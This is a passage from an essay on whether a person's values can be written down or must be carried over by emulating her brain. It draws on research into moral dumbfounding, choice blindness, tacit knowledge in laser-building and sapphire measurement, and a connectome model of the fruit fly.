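The most famous evidence that people cannot explain their values comes from a 2000 study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues. They told about thirty students at the University of Virginia a story about a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday in France. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged every reason the students gave for disapproving, reminding those who mentioned inbreeding about the contraception and those who mentioned emotional damage that there had been none. At the start 20 per cent thought the act was acceptable, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt called maintaining a moral judgement without being able to support it *moral dumbfounding*.

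Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students had good reasons that the interview stopped them from giving. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's reassurances were, from 0 to 100. The promise of secrecy scored 83, but the claim that the relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences scored 20.

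They then reproduced Haidt's interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. None of the 19 who were told that no harm had occurred or would occur changed their minds, and most withdrew reasons they had given earlier. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standards. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

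In a third study, 53 students answered questions about the story in separate surveys over several weeks. Only 14 both believed that the act was harmless and held that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of those 14 had nevertheless disapproved of it. After interviews, only one of the four still disapproved and could not reconcile this with his other answers. Royzman and colleagues report this as a rate of one in 53. This makes dumbfounding look rarer than the study can show, because 39 of the 53 never reached the final test. Among the three students who disapproved personally and had no reason by the researchers' criteria, the rate was one in three, but three students are too few to establish a rate.

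Other researchers still found the effect, but at lower levels. McHugh and colleagues repeated Haidt's interview and then turned it into a computer task for larger groups. Two of the later studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) classed 20 and 16 per cent of participants as dumbfounded, or 32 and 24 per cent when bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" were also counted. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that Royzman's method of excluding people who had reasons was mistaken about half of those it removed. A stricter test cut such errors to under a tenth and still left some people dumbfounded.

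In the computer task, participants read a defence of the behaviour and choose among three replies: there is nothing wrong with it, it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and they can give a reason. Anyone who chooses the third must type the reason on the next page. Participants know this after the first story, so some who later say they have no reason may only want to avoid typing.

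McHugh and colleagues offer a plausible account of how dumbfounding could arise. In their account, people learn to class something as wrong by repeatedly treating it as wrong. For example, a person who dislikes a colleague's gossip may change the subject and stop confiding in him without ever stating a rule. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they may get a lot of practice at condemning them but none at explaining why.

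However, dumbfounding supports the case for copying less than it seems to. A student who says that sex between siblings is wrong has already stated the value, and a specification can include it whether or not the student can justify it. Cushman and colleagues similarly pointed out that Haidt's experiment did not show that the students were following any principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and a sister to have intercourse". The missing reason matters chiefly in new cases. Someone who can't say why the act is wrong may also be unable to say in advance whether the ban covers step-siblings, or siblings who met as adults. A copy could judge each case as it came up, but so could the original person, as long as she was alive and willing to answer questions.

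Most of Royzman's students had unstated values, which they stated when someone asked more fairly. Some of McHugh's participants may have nothing beyond their judgement.

### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test how firmly people hold the opinions they report. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. Each person rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general moral principles, and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned the page, a lightly glued slip holding some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should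 be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

The experimenters asked each participant to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the experimenters had reversed. Participants reported fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

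The undetected reversals moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had originally marked 1 or 9, so indifference does not explain the result. People who described their moral convictions as strong detected no more reversals than anyone else. Those who called themselves politically active detected more of the reversals on current issues, which suggests that having argued about a question before makes an opinion on it more stable.

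This is evidence of misreporting, since a person who argues for one side and then the other must be wrong about their own view at least once, though it does not show which time. Hall and colleagues also point out a problem with the view that a wordless gut feeling was the real value all along, since the reversed statement should then have felt wrong. Many participants may have had no settled opinion to report.

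If so, copying would not help. A copy of a participant would be as easy to fool with a clipboard, and as unsettled about email surveillance, as the participant was. A person who wanted a machine to act on a definite view would still have to form one.

Answering questions about their values may even change what people want, so an interviewer may create some of the values they set out to record. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, and that people sometimes come to like an option more within seconds of being tricked into believing they chose it.

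### Describing suitable conduct and doing something else

*Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes a man known as EVR as probably the best-documented patient whose emotions and behaviour changed after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985. He had been successful in his profession before surgeons removed a tumour from the area, along with damaged tissue from both frontal lobes. Afterwards, his intelligence remained well above average, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a venture that others had warned him against, and divorced twice.

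In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They described social problems to him and asked him to suggest ways of handling them, predict the consequences and reason through moral dilemmas. He did as well as the comparison subjects, or better. He could describe suitable conduct but did not follow it in daily life.

Damasio proposes that the injury prevented feelings linked to past rewards and punishments from returning when EVR considered an option. Some support comes from a card game in which certain packs offer large rewards but lose money overall. *Impaired social response reversal* recounts how healthy players learn to avoid those packs and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from them, whereas patients with damage in this region keep choosing them.

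Another possible explanation, besides Damasio's, is that EVR may have kept his values but failed to recognize the situations that called for them. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested how well people interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. The 20 patients with damage in the same general region as EVR's did worse than 23 healthy volunteers, while 9 patients with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes did not. An interviewer who describes a problem in words has already told the patient who is upset and why, but at work EVR would have had to notice this himself.

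On either explanation, EVR could state his values very well but failed to act on them, so his case is not evidence that people hold values they cannot state. It matters for copying because it shows that a brain can still produce accurate statements of its values after losing whatever normally turns those values into behaviour. An inexact copy of Nora could have the same fault. However, EVR was one patient with a severe injury, and a healthy brain may not separate stating values from acting on them so cleanly.

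Healthy professors show a much milder form of the gap. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) surveyed American academics, comparing 198 ethicists, who state and defend moral views for a living, with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference close to what chance could produce.

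The researchers also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. More than 80 per cent of each group had said that it was bad not to answer students consistently. Those who said so answered 63 per cent of the emails, and those who did not say so answered 61 per cent. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31 per cent answered all three that they received. (Some explained later that by "student" they had meant one whose name they recognized.)

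In the email results, the professors did not act on the standard they endorsed, and many misreported how well they met it. The meat results are harder to classify, because an ethicist who eats beef may be acting against her values, or she may value a good dinner more than she minds doing wrong. In the second case, her conduct follows from her values taken together, and the survey recorded only one of them. Asking someone whether a thing is bad does not establish how she weighs it against other things she cares about. People seldom state these weightings, but a copy of the brain would preserve them.

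But the ethicist may not want to pass on her actual rate of eating meat. If she wishes she ate less, she might prefer to give a machine her published arguments without her appetite. The written statement could then express her values better than a copy of her brain would.

### Whether anyone could write the principles down

The experiments concern what particular people managed to say, but some philosophers hold that no set of principles could capture a mature moral outlook, whoever wrote it. John McDowell argued this in his 1979 article *Virtue and Reason*. In his account, a kind person has something like a perceptual ability to notice what a situation requires. However subtle the rules someone wrote to replace this ability, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike the kind person as wrong. This would happen without any change in her views, because the rules had failed to express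 them.

McDowell argues that people can act consistently and rationally without a formula that guides them, against the objection that consistent behaviour must follow some rule, even if nobody has found it. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil seems to be following a formula, but any finite series of numbers fits many formulas, and someone who states the formula still relies on the pupil to apply its words in the ordinary way. Even in arithmetic, agreement about how to continue depends on shared reactions.

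Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* is the view that morality does not need general principles, because all reasons may depend on context. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a fact can be a reason for doing something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Nora's promise to keep the novel private is normally a reason to do so, but it might not be one if Tom had threatened her into making it.

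Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can take account of context. For example, "Keep your promises, unless the other person obtained them by threats" is still a principle. They also defend principles with a more general exception, such as "a promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not". They argue that finite human beings could not reliably judge new cases well if there were unmanageably many relevant features, so a wise person's judgement could in principle be spelled out.

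Dancy, McKeever and Ridge mainly argue about morality, whereas the case for copying depends on facts about individual people. Nora's judgements could follow six simple rules or be very complicated, whether or not the moral truth is irreducibly complicated. Only the complexity of her judgements affects whether anyone could write her values down.

If an emulation of Nora is possible, then in one sense her values can be written down, since the emulation is a finite program that gives her response to any situation. McDowell could accept this. He denies that an outlook can be reduced to a formula that someone could understand and apply without already sharing the outlook, and a simulation of billions of neurons is not a formula of that kind. Copying could therefore transfer an outlook that nobody could codify for a human reader.

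If McKeever and Ridge are right, on the other hand, their view would not immediately help an engineer. The Outcome Pump from the first section could not use a principle that held "unless some other feature explains why it does not", because recognizing the other feature takes judgement that the machine lacks. If McKeever and Ridge are also right that a wise person's judgement could be fully spelled out, then writing down Nora's values would be a very long project that might one day succeed. Copying her would save time, but it would no longer be the only way. The experiments are compatible with this more optimistic view. They show that people can't always state the principles behind their judgements, but researchers were able to state the principle in the clearest case, which is intended harm.

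### Stated principles inside the copy

People also use the principles they can state to guide and correct themselves. Nora may tell herself that she always keeps her word, and then keep it on an evening when she would otherwise have broken it. Her brain contains both the principle and her habit of following it, so an exact copy has them along with everything she can't express.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, doubt that explicit reasoning has much power over behavior, because ethicists behave no better on average than other professors. But that comparison concerns professional reflection, and a person can follow a principle without being a philosopher. In the earlier survey, 27 per cent of the professors who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47 per cent of the others. None of the twelve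 who gave it the worst rating had. Some may have given up meat because of a principle. Others may have adopted the principle because they already disliked meat, or rated meat-eating as acceptable because they did not intend to stop. The survey cannot separate these groups.

The experiments on explanation provide more direct evidence. Some participants noticed that they had penalized Frank for touching his victim, and then decided that touching made no moral difference. They were using an explicit standard to overrule a reaction. An emulation that reproduced only Nora's quick reactions, on the theory that these were her real values, would lack her ability to correct those reactions.

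People who notice that a judgment contradicts one of their principles may give up either one. Two of the women whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed had condemned Julie and Mark, though they also held that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Both saw the contradiction when the interviewer pointed it out. One withdrew her condemnation, and the other gave up the principle. A list of either woman's stated values, made the day before, would have included the principle but not shown whether she would abandon it. An exact copy of each woman, questioned in the same way, would have made the same choice as she did.

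## How tacit knowledge passes between people, and how far copying a brain resembles it

People regularly pass on skills that they cannot describe. A baker's apprentice learns when dough is ready, although neither the baker nor any recipe book can fully explain how to tell. This gives some support to the idea of copying a brain, because it shows that knowledge can reach a new person without anyone stating it first. People might pass on values in the same way. But apprentices learn by working beside someone, not from a scan of that person's brain, so apprenticeship is only a partial comparison.

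### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that most people can recognize a friend's face in a huge crowd but cannot say how they do it. Thornton (2013) notes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan could mean either that people can't tell everything at once or that there are things they can never tell.

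Polanyi's explanation, according to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), distinguishes a person's awareness of what she is attending to from her awareness of the clues she relies on while doing so. Lowney illustrates this with a portrait of the campaigner Ida B. Wells assembled from many small photographs of other people. Anyone who examines the photographs one by one stops seeing Wells. Likewise, once someone inspects a clue, it no longer works as it did in the original judgement, and inspecting it means relying on further clues. When Nora hears cruelty in a friend's joke, she is relying on his tone, a pause, and what she knows about the person he was teasing. She could name some of these clues afterwards, but a list of tones and pauses would not teach a stranger to hear cruelty.

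In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described how tacit knowledge passes from master to apprentice. The apprentice watches the master and imitates him, trusting him before she can judge the results for herself. In doing so, she picks up rules of the craft that the master does not know he is following. A craft passed on this way can disappear if nobody practises it for a generation, because there are no instructions for reviving it.

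### A laser that nobody built from written instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British physicists learned to build a new gas laser. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with pulses of current too short for an arc to form. It had a working model early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

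In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Many articles on the laser appeared over the next few years, and several groups tried to work from them, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned or visited a laboratory whose laser already worked, or exchanged staff with one. He counted twelve such transfers of know-how, and in four of them somebody moved for a long period.

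Some of the missing knowledge was secret. One scientist said that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contained enough to prove that a group had built the device, but never enough for anyone else to build it. In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

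Thornton recounts, from Collins's later writing, that scientists building lasers in the early days did not necessarily know that the electrical properties of the lead at the top of the laser were important. They copied existing designs, which had short leads, so their lasers worked for a reason they had not understood. Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit *knowledge*, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. But an emulation team would rely on the same effect, since it would hope to copy whatever makes Nora kind without having to identify it.

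In the other, less encouraging episode, a British group built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, and they gave up without finding out why. They may have missed a difference that mattered, or the laser may just have been unreliable, since another scientist told Collins that the big lasers might work one day in five.

Collins chose a new experimental field because it suited his argument, so his study cannot show how much of science depends on tacit knowledge. He also did not claim that written instructions could never be good enough. A later article gave scale drawings, electrical layouts and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

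### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

An object's *quality factor*, or Q, describes how slowly it stops vibrating. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. A team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, which made sapphire promising for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) recounts that physicists outside Russia could not repeat the measurement until 1999, some twenty years later. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures and could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals.

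To measure Q, the physicists hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing with an electric field, and use a laser to track the vibration as it fades. Energy can escape through the thread, its clamp, or the air left in the chamber, so mistakes usually make the reading too low.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group hung it in 20 different ways without success. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow group still believed him because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov and another crystal,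 they measured a high Q. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov was easy to put into words once they had noticed it. He used much shorter threads than they did, hung the crystals on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire they had used, and spent half as long pumping out the air on trial runs. Other details were harder to describe. The thread needed grease, but nobody could say exactly how much. Checkhov sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method, found that some of them had skin too dry for it, and began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

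The leader of the Glasgow group said that patience was the main thing they had learned. They used to believe a reading if several runs in one morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. This patience is the closest thing to a value in either of Collins's studies. The Glasgow physicists already wanted an accurate result, and could have written that down. They acquired a standard for when a result was good enough by spending long days beside Checkhov, who kept to it.

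The Russian result could also be repeated without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge, with a value of each kind

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. In his summary, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to someone trying to learn them.

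*Relational* tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or does not realize that the other person needs to hear it. Suppose Nora refuses to lend her brother money because she thinks he would gamble it away, and has never told anyone why. The value behind her refusal is tacit in this relational sense. A brain copy would carry it in full, because it is in her memory and habits, but she could also explain it to a friend in words.

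*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. Cycling is the usual example. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist who is off balance by an angle α while travelling at speed $v$ must steer into a curve of radius $r$, where

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

A cyclist therefore has to turn more tightly when tipping further, and can turn more gently when going faster. No human could ride by doing this calculation, though a robot with faster reactions might. Collins concludes that science could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, and that only human limits stop people from using the result. Thornton objects that what a robot can do is irrelevant to whether a *person's* knowledge is tacit. Both could be right about Nora. Engineers might one day write out everything that makes her gentle with a frightened child, including how firmly she holds him and when she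 lets go, but Nora would still be unable to explain it.

A copy of her brain would keep only part of her gentleness. It would presumably still want not to hurt the child, but it would need a suitable body, real or simulated, to hold him as she does. With stronger arms, it might grip too hard until it had practised. It might also lack bodily signals that help make her gentle.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people keep it by living in that society. Taber, in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites on knowledge that the society holds. According to Collins, there is no foreseeable way to make this knowledge explicit. He gives the example of a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, but would violate a collective standard of what counts as a right move. Similarly, a machine can do much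 of a master baker's work, but people judge collectively how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

Nora's promise to Tom never to let anyone *publish* his novel depends on a standard of this kind. Reading a page aloud to friends is not publishing. Emailing a chapter to a book group might be, and putting it on a website almost certainly is. People around her share a rough sense of what counts as publishing, which changes as they find new ways to share texts.

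### Keeping a copied value up to date

The copy would start with Nora's sense of "publish" as it stood on the day of the scan. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, a 2008 debate with Clark and Shrager, Collins compares the brain to a well-insulated kettle, which stays hot long after someone turns off the heat. If someone locked him in a room in the morning, he would still speak English that evening, but after a much longer stay he would find that English had changed without him. If the copy ran alone, its grasp of its society's standards would likewise slowly go out of date.

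Conversation might be enough to keep a brain copy up to date. Collins argues that someone can become fluent in the language of a practice by spending time with its practitioners, without ever doing what they do. He has never run a gravitational-wave experiment, but he passed a test of whether he could talk about the subject like a physicist. In related experiments, colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision. He concludes that learning a community's language requires only a minimal body, perhaps little more than ears, a mouth and a larynx. A copy without limbs could therefore keep up with what people mean by "publish". But these tests examined only talk, and a copy could learn to talk well about gentleness without becoming gentle.

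It is not obvious that the copy should keep up. Tom asked for his promise decades ago, and an isolated copy might preserve what he meant by it better than Nora does. Social life keeps people's values in step with those of the people around them, so whoever runs a copy has to decide who it spends time with. If it were mainly with engineers, or with other copies, it would pick up their standards, including any that Nora would have disliked.

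### Whether a society knows things that its members do not

In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), the philosopher of social science Stephen Turner rejects the idea that a society has knowledge of its own. He objects to arguments that mix claims about what *must* be so with factual claims about groups. We cannot establish that a group actually shares something just by arguing that its members could not otherwise understand one another. He proposes instead a "fully social" account of how people understand and interpret. On such an account, Nora's tact could be a set of habits she has built up by dealing with particular people, and her neighbours' habits would resemble hers only because they had dealt with similar people.

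A brain copy made today has all of Nora's tact if Turner is right that no part of it was ever outside her. But if Collins is right that she was drawing on something larger, the copy must stay connected to it. Both views lead to nearly the same practical advice, because a copy that never meets anyone will miss whatever other people learn next.

The philosopher Andy Clark also thinks that minds extend beyond the skull. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) he argued that tools such as pens, paper and software can become part of the machinery with which a person thinks. In their debate, Collins agreed that the skull is not an important boundary but thought that other people mattered far more than equipment. He described a language as a network running through the brains of everyone who speaks it. He also complained that people's relations with their tools are lopsided, because when something goes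 wrong between him and his computer, he is always the one who has to repair it.

Clark accepted this but denied that it settles what belongs to a mind. He could survive without his visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, but while it works, it is part of what he thinks with. The same could be true of a notebook.

The disagreement between Clark and Collins affects what the team would have to give Nora's copy. If Nora settles hard cases by rereading her diary, then on Clark's view a scan of her brain leaves out part of how she decides, and the team can fix this by giving the copy the diary. On Collins's view, the copy needs other people who keep changing their minds and responding to it, which no scan can supply.

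The psychologist Jeff Shrager, the third participant, replied that psychologists had recognized the role of culture since Lev Vygotsky's work early in the twentieth century. Collins conceded this but maintained that no computer would act intelligently until researchers had learned to bring it up like a baby. An emulation of an adult would start with this problem largely solved, because Nora's parents and friends brought her up before the team scanned her brain. The emulation would still need to be able to learn from new people.

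Collins may also have underestimated what machines can learn without an upbringing. Lowney points out that cars now drive themselves through traffic to a destination, which Collins once thought computers would never do because driving depends on social knowledge.

### Written values need a reader

Collins gives a general reason to doubt that writing down a society's standards would get round these difficulties. He uses *string* to mean any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on paper, sound waves in air, or marks on a beach. He holds that a string has to be interpreted before it means anything, and that instructions for interpreting it would only be another string that needs interpreting.

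He connects this with Wittgenstein's argument that a rule never contains all the rules for applying it. In his version of the 2, 4, 6, 8 example from the previous section, as Thornton recounts it, a pupil told to keep adding a 2 could write 82, 822, 8222. In a well-known chant, the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?"

"Never let anyone publish this novel" is also a string. A machine given this string would need to understand "publish" roughly as Nora and her friends do. Even a complete list of values could go wrong if the machine understood the words differently. This is a separate problem from that of the Outcome Pump's owner, who left things out of his wish.

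Thornton thinks Collins makes communication sound more mysterious than it is. To people who use signposts, a signpost simply means "turn left", without their first having to interpret a meaningless object. This fairly describes how Nora reads her own promise. It is less useful to someone designing a machine, because the machine may not share the custom.

Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, also sees a difficulty in putting tacit knowledge into words. He argues that people construct a statement for a particular audience, using their ability to understand that audience, rather than retrieve sentence-like contents they already hold. If so, Nora might explain her promise one way to a child, another way to a lawyer and a third way to a team that interviewed her, and none of these explanations would be a transcript of a rule in her head.

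A scan of Nora's brain is also a string, but a computer has to run it, so nobody needs to understand it. The running program should interpret "publish" as Nora does, so copying transfers her way of interpreting text along with the text. The copy will therefore also interpret its operators' instructions as Nora would, even if the operators meant something else.

### Putting knowledge straight into a brain

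In *Might Knowledge Be Insertable?*, Tillson asks whether surgeons could ever give someone knowledge without any learning, for example by rearranging the connections between neurons. He argues that the idea is coherent. Several of the objections he considers also apply to values.

One objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his example, a surgeon gives a man the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When asked about the brother, the man may realize that he is an only child and drop the belief. He may instead invent details to fill the gaps, or keep asserting both that he has a brother and that he is an only child, in which case he is too irrational to count as believing either. Tillson concludes that inserted knowledge has to fit with a person's other beliefs, and with suitable feelings if the person is to use it sensibly. Loyalty to Tom would have to fit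 in the same way if it were inserted into a stranger who had never met him. Copying Nora's whole brain also copies the surrounding memories and feelings, so the objection is a much greater problem for those who would reproduce only the good parts of a brain, as Mineault and colleagues recommend.

Another objection concerns history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him and by chance turns a dead tree in a swamp into his exact physical double. He held that this Swampman would mean nothing by the word "house", because it had never learned the word from anything. Tillson imagines showing Swampman a film of the lightning strike. Swampman would seem upset, and Tillson finds it pedantic to insist that it wasn't upset or didn't in effect know what had happened. An emulation is in a stronger position than Swampman anyway, because its use of "house", like its loyalty to Tom, comes from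 Nora's past.

Tillson concedes that nobody can insert acquaintance, because to be acquainted with someone is to have been around them. He discusses Derek Parfit's story of a machine that destroys a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. The replica would wrongly believe that the man's mother was his own, and would never have met her. Tillson is unsure whether what the replica has is as good as knowing her. He imagines that she might take the replica in as a kind of surrogate son, if both were willing. Nora's copy would likewise begin with all of Nora's love for her mother, but part of what Nora values is their relationship, and the scan contains only her side of it. Her mother could refuse to have anything to do with the copy.

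### Where copying differs from apprenticeship

An apprentice rebuilds a skill in a different brain, which already has its own habits and opinions. This makes apprenticeship slow, but it also lets the apprentice choose what to adopt. A trainee can learn to operate from a brilliant surgeon who bullies the nurses, and decide not to bully anyone. A copy of the surgeon's brain would have the skill immediately, with no risk of misunderstanding the lesson, but it would also bully the nurses.

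Collins's field studies support the case for copying less than they first seem to, because the processes are so different. The studies are good evidence that written instructions can fail to convey a skill and that working beside an expert can succeed, but they provide almost no evidence that duplicating a thing succeeds. The closest attempt at duplication in either study was the replica laser that never worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from people who had "all the particulars" but had never built a laser themselves. The technicians who scan Nora would be such go-betweens, since they need not share her values or understand them. They could succeed only by carrying over far more detail than anyone could pass on in conversation.

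Nobody would have learned Nora's values from her, either. One British laboratory failed to build the laser and bought one from a manufacturer. This gave its physicists the beam they needed but did not teach them how to make a laser. People who owned a copy of Nora could similarly consult her judgement as often as they liked without coming to understand it.

Collins studied lasers partly because it was easy to tell whether the knowledge had been passed on by checking whether the laser worked. The sapphire measurement was nearly as clear a test, because it is hard to keep a crystal ringing by accident. Values have no such plain test. When scientists dispute what the right result is, they face a problem Collins calls the *experimenters' regress*. They can tell whether an experiment was done properly only by checking that it gave the right result, but they can find out the right result only from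 an experiment done properly.

A team with a copy of Nora could face the same circular problem. Suppose that after a year the copy allows a student to put one chapter of Tom's novel online. Whether the copying went well depends on whether Nora would have allowed it too after such a year, and to know that, the team would already have to know what her values imply for this case. The team could ask Nora while she is alive, but she has not spent a year as a program.

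The Glasgow physicists trusted Checkhov through months of failure because of how he had worked during one week in their laboratory. When the crystal rang, it confirmed that they had been right to trust him. People might come to trust a copy of Nora after watching it behave well for a week, but never get a result that showed whether they were right.

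## Which physical properties of a brain a copy must capture

The British physicists whose replica laser never worked may have missed a single difference that mattered. A team copying Nora's brain would run the same risk with far more parts. A brain has several layers of physical detail, and no existing scan records them all:

- *Wiring* is which neurons connect to which, and at how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Neuroscientists call a map of the wiring a *connectome*.
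- *Synaptic strength* is how much a signal at a given junction affects the next cell.
- *Electrical properties* determine how readily a cell fires, and depend on the channels in its membrane.
- *Neuromodulators* are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond without changing their wiring. What they do to a cell depends on its receptors.
- *Signals from the body* include hormones, hunger and thirst.

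*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats the question of which of these details an emulation needs as strictly empirical. Most of the relevant experiments are on flies and worms. Worms prefer some conditions to others, though nobody thinks they want to want things, as Lewis's account of valuing requires. If a map of a worm's 302 neurons is not enough to predict its preferences, a map of Nora's neurons is unlikely to be enough to predict hers.

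### How much the wiring of a fly explains

The best evidence that wiring alone can carry preferences comes from a model of one female fruit fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons using very little information about each.

| Property | Source of the model's values |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and at how many synapses | Electron microscope images of the fly's brain |
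| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Software predictions of the chemical it releases |
| Resting voltage, firing threshold, time constants and delays | Earlier fly studies, with the same values for every cell |
| Effect of one synapse on the next cell | One number for the whole brain, which the researchers tuned |
| Neuromodulation, hunger and the shapes of cells | None, because the model leaves them out |

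Each neuron $i$ in the model has a voltage $v_i$, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input $g_i$, which starts at zero. When neuron $j$ fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to the input of every neuron that $j$ connects to:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ji}, \qquad w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji} \times 0.275 \text{ mV}.$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and the sign is positive if $j$ is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The input then fades, and while it lasts it pulls the voltage away from rest:

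$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{5 \text{ ms}}, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i + 52 \text{ mV})}{20 \text{ ms}}.$$

The neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52. Under these equations, one spike crossing about 160 synapses at once is enough to fire a resting cell. The researchers chose 0.275 so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

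Sugar made the simulated fly start to feed, and adding a bitter taste suppressed the response, as in real flies. This behavior depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the weights at random. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons labelled Ir94e suppresses feeding, whereas other scientists had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the researchers used light to switch on the neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar.

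Overall, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. However, 106 of them concerned whether activating a given type of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis, and most types do not have this effect. The model got 101 of these right, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have got 92 right. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84 per cent for the other predictions.

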